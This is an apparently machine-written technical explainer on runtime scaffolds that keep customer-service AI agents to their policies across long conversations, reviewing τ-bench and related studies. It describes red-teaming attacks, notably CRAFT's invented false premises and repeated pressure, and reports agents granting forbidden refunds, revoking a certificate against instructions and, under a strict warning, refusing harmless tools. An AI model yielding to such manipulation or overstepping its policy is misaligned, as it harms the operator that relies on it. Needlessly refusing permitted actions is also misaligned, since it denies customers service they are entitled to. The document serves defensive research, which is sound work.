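# Keeping AI agents to their rules across a long conversation: policy reminders, refusal records and other runtime scaffolds

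## How an agent's rules lose their hold during a conversation

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using numerical weights set during training. An agent is a language model that talks with a user and can also act through tools, which are software functions that do things like cancel a booking or issue a refund. Companies use agents in customer service and give each one a policy, which is a set of written rules about what the agent may and may not do.

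An agent may refuse a request at turn 3 of a conversation and grant the same request at turn 15, even though its rules haven't changed. This decline in the agent's adherence to its policy over a conversation is called erosion. One response is to train the model further. Another is to leave the weights unchanged and use a scaffold, which is anything the surrounding program adds at run time to keep the agent consistent.

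### What the model reads

The model keeps no memory of the conversation between replies. It produces each reply from its context, which is all the text it reads beforehand. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, assembles this text, runs the tools and stores the state of the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent follows, and a customer-service agent follows the same one. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the context and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns a message, which ends the turn. When the user writes back, the harness adds the new message to everything that came before it, including old tool results. At turn 15,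 the model therefore rereads its instructions and turns 1 to 14.

Model suppliers build their interfaces around this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface stores no history by default, so the harness has to send the full history with every request (a beta feature can hold it on Anthropic's side for a short while). Developers can also write earlier "assistant" messages themselves. Because the harness supplies the history, it can add to it, shorten it or put a rule back into it, and most scaffolds depend on being able to do this.

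Each piece of context has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), a label that marks where the text came from. The policy is usually in the system prompt, the text under the system role at the start of the context. According to Bolin, OpenAI's interface ranks roles, from most weight to least, as system, developer (the company that builds on the model), user and assistant. The ranking influences the model's output, but no program enforces it.

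### A customer who keeps asking

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a policy for a simulated airline's agent. The agent may cancel and refund any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, it may cancel an economy or basic economy ticket only if the customer bought travel insurance and has a reason the insurance covers, such as illness or bad weather.

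A customer whose plans have changed wants a refund on a basic economy ticket bought nine days ago without insurance. At turn 3 the agent looks up the booking, finds that none of the conditions for a refund holds, and refuses. At turn 6 the customer repeats the request. At turn 9 the customer mentions having lost a job and needing the money. At turn 12 the customer asks again, now saying that the booking was a mistake and the agent would only be correcting an error. At turn 15 the customer says that an airline employee promised an exception by phone.

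None of these four requests changes a fact that the policy depends on. The booking date, the missing insurance and the flight's status are the same as at turn 3, so if the agent cancels the ticket at turn 15, its adherence to the policy has eroded.

### Three causes of erosion

Three quite different things may have gone wrong by turn 15, and each calls for its own remedy.

A rule can remain in the context word for word and still lose influence as text builds up after it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that prohibitions weakened in this way with no adversary present, though it used formatting rules, such as a ban on bullet points, as stand-ins for real policies. The decline need not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured, turn by turn, how far the next-word probabilities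 of three older open models moved from those of a stronger reference model. It then regressed each turn's change in distance on the current distance, where a negative slope means that a large distance tends to shrink again. The distances settled around a level instead of growing. However, those models were playing customers and had no company policy to follow. Drift may also level off too late to stop an agent from breaking its policy. The natural remedy is to restate the rule close to the point where the model has to decide.

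The rule may instead have left the context. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older parts with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. In one experiment in Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026), a model that never broke a rule while the rule was visible, even in a long context, broke it in 60% of trials once the summary left the rule out. Compaction did not weaken rules in a system prompt that the harness preserved. The airline's written policy is therefore safe, but the summary may omit a fare condition that a tool returned at turn 3, or the record of the refusal. How often agents break a rule after losing it depends on the setting. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, on a set of software tasks, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in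 0.3% where the summary had kept it. Chen's scenarios end with a direct request for the forbidden action, as the airline customer's conversation does, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The remedy for this kind of loss is to keep the rule where the summariser cannot change or remove it.

In the remaining case, the rule is present and the model's own reasoning refers to it, but the user talks the agent out of following it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt contained an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, and suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was worded as a plain fact and carried a small, unlikely fine, every model complied at most 9% of the time after an employee mentioned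 a deadline. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, one model recovered fully and the other eleven complied between 0% and 45% of the time. Blunt claims of authority were less effective than deadlines at getting the models to break the rule.

In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, so repeating the rule would have added no new information. It may help to add text that addresses the argument itself, for instance by stating that hardship is no ground for a refund, or to use a mechanism that takes the decision away from the model. Two features of the experiment limit how far its results carry over. Most models complied fully when the regulation was worded as a command with no fine mentioned, and airline policies consist largely of commands. The conversations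 also ran to two turns at most, so they show the effect of an argument but give little evidence about the effect of length. A neutral "can you double-check that?" left between 80% and 100% of the compliant answers intact.

An operator can often tell the causes apart by looking at what the harness sent to the model at turn 15. If the rule is missing from that text, compaction or some other edit removed it. If the rule is there and the agent cites it while granting an exception, the customer's argument persuaded the agent. If the rule is there and the agent acts as though it were not, later text has probably outweighed it. Real cases can be harder to sort because the causes can occur together. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a set of workplace tests, a user instructed the model Muse Glimmer 30B not to revoke a security certificate without a particular manager's approval. After the fourth repeated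 prompt, the model revoked it through an emergency option. Both text and pressure had accumulated by then, as they do with the airline customer.

### Where a scaffold can act

Operators often build several kinds of scaffold. A reminder is policy text, or a pointer to it, that the harness inserts again during the conversation. A transient message is shown to the model for a single reply and then removed by the harness. A refusal ledger is the harness's structured record of what the customer asked, what the agent refused, under which rule, and what would change the answer. Pinning keeps chosen rules out of compaction and puts them back unchanged. A rail is a programmed rule that steers or blocks the course of a conversation, and a handoff transfers the customer to a human employee. The table shows how turn 15 of the airline conversation passes through the loop.

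| Step | What happens at turn 15 | What can act here |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives | The customer claims that an employee promised an exception | The harness can look the request up in the refusal ledger; a rail can send it down a fixed path; a handoff can end the agent's part |
| Harness checks the length of the history | Fourteen turns and several tool results have accumulated | Compaction shortens the history; pinning preserves the rules |
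| Harness assembles the context | System prompt, tool descriptions, history and new message go in | A reminder or a ledger entry goes in with them |
| Model produces its output | It writes a reply or requests the cancellation tool | No scaffold; the output depends on the weights and the context |
| Harness receives a tool request | The agent asks to cancel the reservation | A rail can block the request; code inside the tool can reject it |
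| Harness receives a reply | The agent refuses, or announces a refund | The harness can add a refusal to the ledger and delete a transient message |

If the agent requests a tool and the harness runs it, the harness adds the result to the context and returns to the length check.

Reminders, ledger entries and pinned rules all work through what the model reads, so they make a correct decision more likely but can't guarantee it. A check in code does not depend on the model's decision. The simulated airline of Yao and colleagues has both kinds of rule. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the software returns an error. But the conditions for cancellation exist only as text, and the policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the interface through which the agent calls its tools). If an agent gives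 in at turn 15 and cancels a ticket that doesn't meet the conditions, the software will process the cancellation.

The airline could enforce that rule in the cancellation tool. The database records booking date, fare class and insurance, so a few lines of code could check them before issuing a refund, and a customer could not get around the rule by arguing with the agent. But code like this can only check recorded facts. The agent learns from the conversation whether an insured customer is really ill, and a check on the tool doesn't stop the agent from promising a refund that the airline then has to refuse. Operators therefore need scaffolds for whatever they cannot enforce with a database check.

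### How researchers measure adherence

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), the benchmark for which Yao and colleagues built the simulated airline. A second language model plays the customer, improvising the wording from private instructions that set the customer's identity, wishes and temperament. The agent receives the policy as its system prompt and has tools to read and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the only final state the policy allows and that the agent's messages include any information the customer needed. The agent must pass both checks. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

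The database check is quick and mostly objective, but it covers only the end state. An agent still passes if it makes a permitted change without first asking the customer to confirm, as the policy requires. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) used a revised version and still judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. They also found that the scoring program discarded conversations in which the agent repeatedly returned nothing. One small model's score on the airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7% once empty replies counted as failures. This scoring flaw matters little for strong models. GPT-4o, the best of the models that Yao and colleagues tested in June 2024, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks, while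 Yano and colleagues measured 85.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89.3% for GLM-5.2.

An agent with a high pass rate may still give in to a persistent customer, because only some of the simulated customers press for exceptions. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 sound tasks in which the customer does, and counted how often each of 13 models granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to do so as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two were about equally reliable on the benchmark's ordinary measure. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) raises a further doubt, calling simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones.

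When a customer wants something forbidden, the attack success rate is a more direct measure. It is the share of test conversations in which the user obtains the forbidden action. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) adapted τ-bench to measure it in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. To find tasks where granting the request breaks a rule, they ran the airline tasks with an agent that had no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones and inspected the differences by hand. This left 20 tasks. An agent that makes a mistake in one of them, such as calling the wrong tool, fails the original benchmark, but the attack counts as a success only if the customer gets the forbidden action.

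When the agent was GPT-4o, the ordinary simulated customer got it to take the forbidden action in 42.5% of conversations, a customer told to insist did so in 47.5%, and an attacker who planned how to get around the policy did so in 70.0%. Each figure comes from 80 conversations, so the insistent customer succeeded in four more than the ordinary one. However, Nakash and colleagues noticed that a false premise that failed at first often worked when the attacker raised it again later.

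Because a model's output varies from run to run, they repeated every task four times and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester runs n trials and c of them succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k trials, drawn at random from the n, include no success. Suppose the airline customer tries in n = 4 separate conversations and gets the refund in c = 1. For k = 1 the result is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, which is simply the attack success rate. For k = 2 there are six possible pairs of trials, three of which contain no success, so pass@2 = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. For k = 3 it is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and for k = 4 it is 1, since any draw of all four trials includes the successful one. An agent that holds firm three times out of four thus offers poor protection against a customer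 who is willing to start again.

Yao and colleagues use a similar-looking measure, pass^k, for the chance that all k attempts succeed. It suits an operator who wants the agent to hold firm every time. If holding firm counts as success, the same four trials give pass^2 = C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 0.5.

In both measures, k counts separate conversations, so the customer's five requests between turn 3 and turn 15 count as one attempt. The score is the same whether the agent gave in at the first request or the last. To observe erosion, a tester also has to record the turn at which the agent gave in.

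## What to restate: the whole policy, the relevant part or a short reminder

A reminder is the simplest scaffold to build, since the harness only has to add some text to the context before the model replies. The operator still has to decide what that text should contain. When the airline customer writes at turn 15 that an employee promised an exception, the harness could insert any of these:

- the full policy, which covers bookings, baggage and compensation as well as refunds
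- only the passage on cancellations, with its conditions on booking time, airline cancellations and insurance
- a one-line pointer, such as "Check the cancellation rules in your instructions before you reply"
- a question that the model must answer before it writes to the customer, such as "Which condition for a refund does this booking meet?"

Reminders were used earlier as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In 2023, researchers proposed "self-reminders", which wrapped a user's question to ChatGPT in instructions to answer responsibly. The same wording could serve every user because it relied on general standards the model had learned in training. But an airline's fare rules are only in the model's context, so a reminder has to repeat them or direct the model back to them.

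### Three defences against a customer with a plan

Nakash and colleagues at IBM made the most direct comparison of these options. Their strategic attacker, CRAFT, uses several language models. One copies out the parts of the policy relevant to the request. Another invents a false premise that would make the request permissible, and a third lists facts the customer should not mention. The last one talks to the agent, repeating or adapting the premise whenever the agent resists. To get a refund on the basic economy ticket, it might claim to have bought insurance and fallen ill, and avoid mentioning the fare class or the change of plans.

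The team tried three defences on five agent models. They ran each combination of model and defence through the usual 80 conversations (20 airline tasks, four times each), with GPT-4o playing the customer. The "hierarchy prompt" gave the policy only once, marked off with tags at the start of the conversation, and added an instruction that ranked the policy first, other system instructions second and the user last. The full-policy reminder inserted the whole policy before each reply as a transient message, under the words "Reminder: The following policy must be strictly followed". The third defence worked the same way but inserted only the fragments relevant to the customer's request.

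The table shows attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. The averages give each model equal weight.

| Agent model | No defence | Hierarchy prompt | Full policy | Relevant fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 68.8 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.5 | 70.0 | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 80.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 71.2 |
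| Average, strategic attacker | 67.5 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 51.5 |
| Average, plain simulated customer | 50.2 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 34.0 |

Ranking the policy above the user made little difference on average. Repeating the policy helped more, and repeating only the relevant part helped most, cutting the average success rate by 16 points for both kinds of customer. Nakash and colleagues suggest that a short, targeted reminder focuses the model's attention without overloading its context.

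The averages combine very different results for individual models. Fragments roughly halved the strategic attacker's success rate against the two GPT-4o models, but lowered it by only 12.5 points for Llama and 8.8 for Qwen, and raised it for DeepSeek. Either the models or the set-up could explain the gap, because the GPT-4o models called their tools through the supplier's own interface, while the other three wrote their reasoning and tool requests as ordinary text.

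The advantage of fragments over the full policy is even less certain. Fragments did better for all five models against the strategic attacker, but for four of them the difference was only one to three conversations out of 80. GPT-4o was the only model with a large difference, at thirteen conversations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for repeating the rules than for repeating only fragments of them.

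DeepSeek's apparent decline may be partly due to a clerical error. Elsewhere in the same paper, the same attacker's success rate against undefended DeepSeek is 53.8%, not 48.8%. The lower figure and the corresponding ones for pass@2, pass@3 and pass@4 are identical to the results when DeepSeek was the attacker, so the comparison of defences probably uses the wrong baseline. With the 53.8% baseline, fragments gave the attacker two extra successes, not six, in 80 conversations. Reminders don't seem to have helped DeepSeek, but there is little evidence that they harmed it.

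The reminders lose some of their benefit when a strategic customer can start new conversations. The chance that the customer succeeds at least once in four attempts (pass@4) averaged 85% with no defence and 76% with fragments. According to the paper's text, pass@4 is above 80% even with the best defence, but the per-model figures don't support this. The effect again varied by model. Fragments reduced pass@4 from 85% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 80% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini, but left Llama at 90%. Against the plain simulated customer, the benefit did not shrink with repeated attempts, and fragments reduced average pass@4 from 69% to 51%.

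Reminders don't stop CRAFT partly because it gives the agent false facts as well as attacking the rules. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component that devises the false premise, CRAFT's success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 70% to 46.6%, close to the 42.5% achieved by the plain customer. A reminder that uninsured tickets are non-refundable does not contradict a customer who claims to have insurance. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents broke organisational rules in 286 of 300 risky cases when their prompts left the rules out. Adding high-level rules without the facts needed to apply them still left 122 violations.

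The airline's harness already holds the booking record that the agent looked up at turn 3, so it can put the relevant facts next to the rule: the customer booked nine days ago without insurance, and the flight is operating as planned.

### Finding the relevant rules in a live conversation

The fragments in the IBM experiment were easier to produce than they would be in practice. For each task, the team gave Llama 3.3 70B the policy and the customer's request, and told it to copy word for word every passage that might matter. The team stored the results in advance, and the harness looked them up by task number. A live harness would have no task number or statement of what the customer really wants, only the customer's messages, which a strategic customer writes to conceal the disqualifying facts. The 51.5% is therefore closer to a best case for fragments than to a forecast.

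Evidence from agents that select rules as they work suggests a smaller benefit. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that had to respect a user's earlier corrections, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files. In a first test with six models, the agents satisfied 31.6% of the user's preferences with no rules shown, 55.0% with all 29 shown and 54.0% with only the relevant ones shown. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, selecting the relevant rules reduced violations in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but only by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. In some of these combinations, results varied by far more than that between simulated users. No one was trying to talk these agents out of their rules, and a long airline policy might benefit more from selection than a list of 29 preferences. Still, both studies suggest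 that an operator who can't build a reliable selector loses fairly little by repeating everything, apart from the cost of the extra text.

An operator can also choose rules according to the action the agent is about to take, without interpreting the customer's story. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to turn the airline policy into a separate checklist for each tool that changes a booking or issues compensation. The cancellation checklist then applies to every cancellation, whether the customer mentions illness, a lost job or a promise from an employee.

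Checklists can lose context, though. Kang and colleagues gave theirs to a verifier, a second model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. Agents passed 44.2% of the tasks that called for a permitted change when the verifier had both the checklist and the original policy, and 28.8% when it had only the checklist. The checklist-only verifier also had to block an action if any item was unmet, so the missing policy text may not account for the whole drop. It still makes sense to keep the full policy in the system prompt and use a fragment only as an addition to it.

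All five models in the IBM experiment date from 2024, and newer models resist the same attack much better. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran CRAFT on GPT-5.4 with the same 20 tasks and four attempts at each. With no defence, the attacker succeeded in 20.0% of conversations, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o in the IBM experiment, although the two studies may have used different attacking models.

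The PolicyGuide paper did not test a plain reminder, but its system includes something similar. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation, identifies the policy step the agent has yet to complete and inserts guidance on that step before the agent replies. A customer's claim to have insurance does not satisfy a condition until a tool result confirms it. With PolicyGuide, the attacker succeeded in 7 of 80 conversations (8.7%) instead of 16. The system also intercepts the agent's first unauthorised change after each customer message, so the improvement can't all be credited to the guidance.

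### Making the model answer a question first

The harness can go further than giving the model a reminder to read, and require it to write something about the rule before it replies. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) does this with a fixed form whose field names are questions, which the model answers in order. For the airline customer, the form might ask for the rule on cancellations, the conditions this booking meets, the evidence for each, and finally the reply. Because a language model produces text from beginning to end, it writes out the rule and applies it to the case just before it writes the reply.

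Karov and colleagues tested this in Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents that stores its rules as conditions and actions ("when X, then Y"). The queries, laid out as a form, guided three steps: choosing the rules that apply, calling tools and writing the reply. They ran GPT-4o on 87 scenarios, five times each. It succeeded in 81.5% of runs when it answered directly, 86.1% when it first reasoned in its own words and 90.2% when it filled in the form.

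Some of the scenarios that only the form passed required the agent to decide whether to apply a rule again after following it once. The airline has a similar problem, since its ban on refunds still applies after the agent refuses one at turn 3. Under Parlant's instructions, the model should generally treat a prohibition as continuing through the conversation, whereas an instruction to mention an offer is complete once the agent has mentioned it.

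The form's advantage over free reasoning is modest, at about 18 of 435 runs, and the comparison was not quite even. All three versions included worked examples, but only the form's examples showed the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. Parlant's developers ran the test themselves, on a single model family. Each scenario called for a single reply at the end of a prepared conversation, so the results don't show whether the form would still work if a customer kept pushing. The form also made the step that writes the reply produce about eleven times as much text.

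A test on a newer model points to a smaller effect. As a comparison for PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review each of its own pending changes against the policy and the checklist before making it. The share of airline tasks it passed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 50%. Among the 24 tasks in which the agent had to refuse, the number it handled correctly every time rose from 18 to 20, and to all 24 with a separate verifier that had the same material. A model that has already accepted the customer's argument may accept it again when it reviews its own decision.

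Making a model write out its reasoning or the current rules before it answers can lower its adherence. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found, across 15 models, that explicit reasoning can reduce how well a model follows instructions. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in conversations where the user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. When the model had to list the current rules before each answer, its adherence fell from 79% to 59%, and its list was correct only 0.3% of the time. When the harness supplied a correct list with every request, adherence rose from 80% to 88% on a similar set of conversations.

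Larger models would presumably keep better lists. But the contrast suggests that, as a precaution, the harness should fill in the rule's text in a form like Parlant's, so that the model only has to apply it.

### Wording the reminder

The one-line pointer has the weakest support of the four options. Nakash and colleagues did not test one, and indirect evidence suggests that a reminder needs more substance. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) examined which part of a protective text makes it effective. An agent had access to a tool that supposedly reported a computer's status but actually stole files. Han placed different warnings in the tool's description and ran each version 60 times, across three models.

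One warning required the agent to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to refuse if it could not. With this warning, the agent used the malicious tool in 10.0% of runs. With filler of the same length and format, it did so in 96.7%, barely better than with no warning. With a shorter warning that required the agent to check only where the tool came from, the figure was 86.7%. The improvement evidently came from the instruction to carry out a specific check, the instruction to refuse by default, or both, since Han did not test them separately.

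A pointer such as "remember to follow the policy" differs somewhat from Han's filler because it refers to real rules elsewhere in the context, but it requires no particular check. A reminder based on Han's result would be closer to this: "Before cancelling, confirm in the booking record that the ticket is less than 24 hours old, that the airline cancelled the flight, or that the customer has insurance and a covered reason. If you cannot confirm one of these, do not cancel." It is uncertain whether the result transfers to customer service, because the hidden attacker in Han's experiment was a tool, not a customer. Han also tested one model with a user who insisted on going ahead after the agent had refused, which raised use of the malicious tool from 0% to at most 8.3%.

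Refusing by default can also keep agents from taking permitted actions. In another of Han's tests, the same warning on a harmless tool reduced the tool's use from 92.8% to 51.7%. The agents usually finished the task another way, but an airline agent with only one cancellation tool couldn't, and might turn away customers who are entitled to a refund.

The suggested wording also turns a prohibition into a task, which fits Gamage's finding that prohibitions weakened over a conversation while required actions held up. Unlike "Do not refund non-refundable tickets", "confirm the booking date first" gives the agent something to do, and the harness can look for the resulting tool call. The airline would still need the prohibition for cases where the check fails.

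Precise wording also seems to help. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that led users through reflective questions. Replies averaged 3.8 sentences in one study, where the agent was told to "avoid long responses", and 2.3 in the next, where it was given a limit of two sentences. Instructions about manner, such as not being overly agreeable, worked partly or not at all. An airline should therefore expect its agent to follow exact refund conditions more reliably than an instruction to stay firm with persistent customers.

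Stern wording does little to make up for imprecision. The hierarchy prompt in the IBM experiment called the policy the highest authority and instructed the model never to break it, yet it lowered the strategic attacker's average success by only 3.5 points. Mild wording, however, can make violations more likely. The purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested broke a regulation far more readily when it was written as a plain fact with a small fine than when it was written as a command. A reminder that "basic economy tickets are normally non-refundable" also invites violations, because "normally" implies that exceptions exist.

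A reminder can also do harm by mentioning rules that no longer apply. Varshney and Yadav compared two lists of rules supplied by the harness. One contained only the rules in force, while the other added withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow". The model obeyed withdrawn rules 13% of the time with no list, 15% with the first list and 38% with the second. If the airline once waived its rules during a storm, the reminder should leave that waiver out rather than say it has expired.

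None of these experiments isolated the effect of giving the reason for a rule, so it is harder to say whether a reminder should include it. A reason could help the agent answer an argument the policy didn't anticipate, but it could also give the customer something new to dispute. For example, if the reminder explains that the fare is cheap because the airline can count on the income, the customer can offer to pay the difference. A reminder could instead rule out specific arguments without giving a reason, as in "financial hardship and promises made by phone are not grounds for a refund", but the operator then has to anticipate which arguments customers will make.

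## When and where to insert the reminder

Four settings determine how the harness delivers the operator's reminder. The harness can put the reminder at the start of the context, beside the policy, or at the end, just before the agent's reply. It can give the text the system role or the user role. It can delete the text after one reply or keep it in the history. The fourth setting is the trigger, which could be every turn, every few turns, a particular event, or a measured change in the agent's behaviour.

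Nakash and colleagues inserted their reminders before every reply and tested no other timing. Other researchers have varied the settings, though mostly in tasks that have little to do with refunds.

### Position and role

A model might ignore its system prompt because of the text's position, its role or the label that marks it as a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these possible causes in *Position, Role or Label?*. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different places to save a file. They kept the wording fixed while changing the order, the role and how the text was split into messages, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

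When one message contained two conflicting instructions, each model followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%, and the Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one.

A harness that adds the reminder to the end of the customer's message may therefore weaken it, because the refund request comes first. Putting the reminder in a separate message after the customer's avoids this problem, and with some models the reminder also benefits from coming last. But the experiment used arbitrary instructions, and a model may weigh a company's prohibition against a customer's plea differently.

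Position seems to matter less when instructions are compatible. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models followed it. A well-known finding is that models use the beginning and end of a context better than the middle, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that this came from question answering, where the model has to find one passage, and that a standing rule is a different kind of text.

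When a policy line in the system message at the start of the context conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages above user messages, followed the policy in most cases. On tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, Laddha and colleagues also tried putting the same line at the start of the context as a user message, labeled as coming from the operator. All 14 models followed it more often there than in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

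That comparison put the policy at the start of the context, whereas a reminder usually goes near the end. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, reports a similar preference for that position. The paper describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose harness places each reminder last in the context, as a user message. Early versions used the system role, and Bui writes that user-role reminders produced "noticeably higher compliance", but gives no figures. Bui suggests that after 40 turns another system message no longer stands out, while a user message looks like a new event that needs a response. OpenDev may not always use the user role, since the paper also describes its error-recovery advice as a system message.

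Other results are mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared the same block of 160 rules in the system prompt and in the user's message. Moving it to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a Qwen model, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The choice can matter more for speech models. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that most of the speech models it tested could not follow instructions about speaking style in a system message. They followed the instructions better at first when these were in a user message, but their style still deteriorated over the conversation.

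An operator therefore has to compare reminders in the system and user roles on its own model, if the supplier allows both. Qwen 3.5's message format doesn't, because it rejects any system message that isn't at the start of the conversation. A reminder in the user role creates a security risk because it resembles something the customer could have typed.

When and where a reminder is inserted probably matters less than what it says. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identical instructions about how to carry out a task in four positions. Models complied 26% of the time when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when it was repeated. But the content of the instructions explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as their position did.

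### Deleting the reminder or keeping it

If the harness inserts the full policy before every reply and keeps each copy, the context at turn 15 contains the policy sixteen times, counting the system prompt. Deleting each copy after use avoids this and keeps outdated reminders out of the context. For example, a reminder at turn 3 might list the customer's flight as operating normally. If the airline cancels the flight before turn 15, the customer becomes entitled to a refund, but the old reminder, if kept, contradicts the new booking record.

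The drawback is that a transient reminder from turn 12 is gone at turn 15, when the agent has to decide, and can affect that decision only through the reply it helped to produce. Because that reply stays in the history, a refusal that states the rule and the booking date is more useful than "I'm afraid I can't help with that." None of the studies discussed here compared transient reminders with permanent ones, so the case for either rests on these practical considerations.

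### Choosing an interval

Gamage proposed a way to calculate how many turns to leave between reminders, based on a study of 4,416 test conversations in which 12 models each helped to debug a web application. At turn 2, the model read a file with eight rules. Three required it to write something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After some routine requests, the user asked for a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

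The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed four of the rules, in percent of 30 conversations at each depth.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Never use "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |

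The study's main result, a fall in compliance from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, thus concerns one rule in one model. Mistral followed three of the five prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every conversation depth. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 conversations. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag more than half the time, even at turn 5, so models can also break rules that require an action.

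Gamage defines the Safe Turn Depth (STD) as the point where adherence to a rule falls to 50%, found by drawing a straight line between two tested depths:

STD = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with adherence above 50%, t₂ is the next tested turn, and c₁ and c₂ are the adherence rates at those turns. Mistral avoided bullet points in 16 of 30 conversations at turn 10 and in 11 of 30 at turn 13. The formula gives

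STD = 10 + (0.533 − 0.5) / (0.533 − 0.367) × 3 = 10.6

Based on this, Gamage recommends restating the rules at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen 3.5, whose reported depth is 7.1.

The term "safe" is too generous, because the model breaks the rule half the time at that depth. An airline that wants the agent to follow the rule in 95% of conversations could replace 0.5 with 0.95 in the formula, but Mistral was already below 95% at turn 5, so the data would give no usable interval. The estimate of the safe depth is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns.

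Qwen's reported figure of 7.1 also can be reproduced only with data from conversations without the extra tools. By definition, the calculation should use the conversations in which the harness added 20 complex tool descriptions to the context. Qwen avoided bullet points in at most 13% of those conversations at any depth, so adherence never crossed 50%. For an agent with many tools, a reminder every seven turns could come far too late.

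Gamage did not test reminders. Gamage states in the abstract that restating the rules before the Safe Turn Depth restores compliance, but the three versions of the experiment differed only in their tool descriptions, and the harness never repeated the rules. The recommended intervals are therefore inferred from how adherence declined, on the assumption that a reminder returns the model to its starting point.

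Reminders may also be better timed by tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text) than by turns. In Gamage's regression, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, and the turn number had no clear effect of its own. For Mistral, 10.6 turns corresponded to about 15,000 tokens. An airline agent could reach that total after a few long lists of flights, or have a long argument with a customer in far fewer tokens, so a harness that counts tokens since the last reminder would adapt better. A token count is still only an approximate guide, because the kind of text matters too. In two other models, Gamage replaced the complex tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length. The neutral descriptions produced 38% of the original effect in one model and none of it in the other.

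### From bullet points to refunds

Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on disclosing passwords, because both suppress something the model would otherwise do, but acknowledges that no one has checked whether rules with real consequences weaken at the same rate. There are several reasons to expect rules about refunds to weaken at a different rate.

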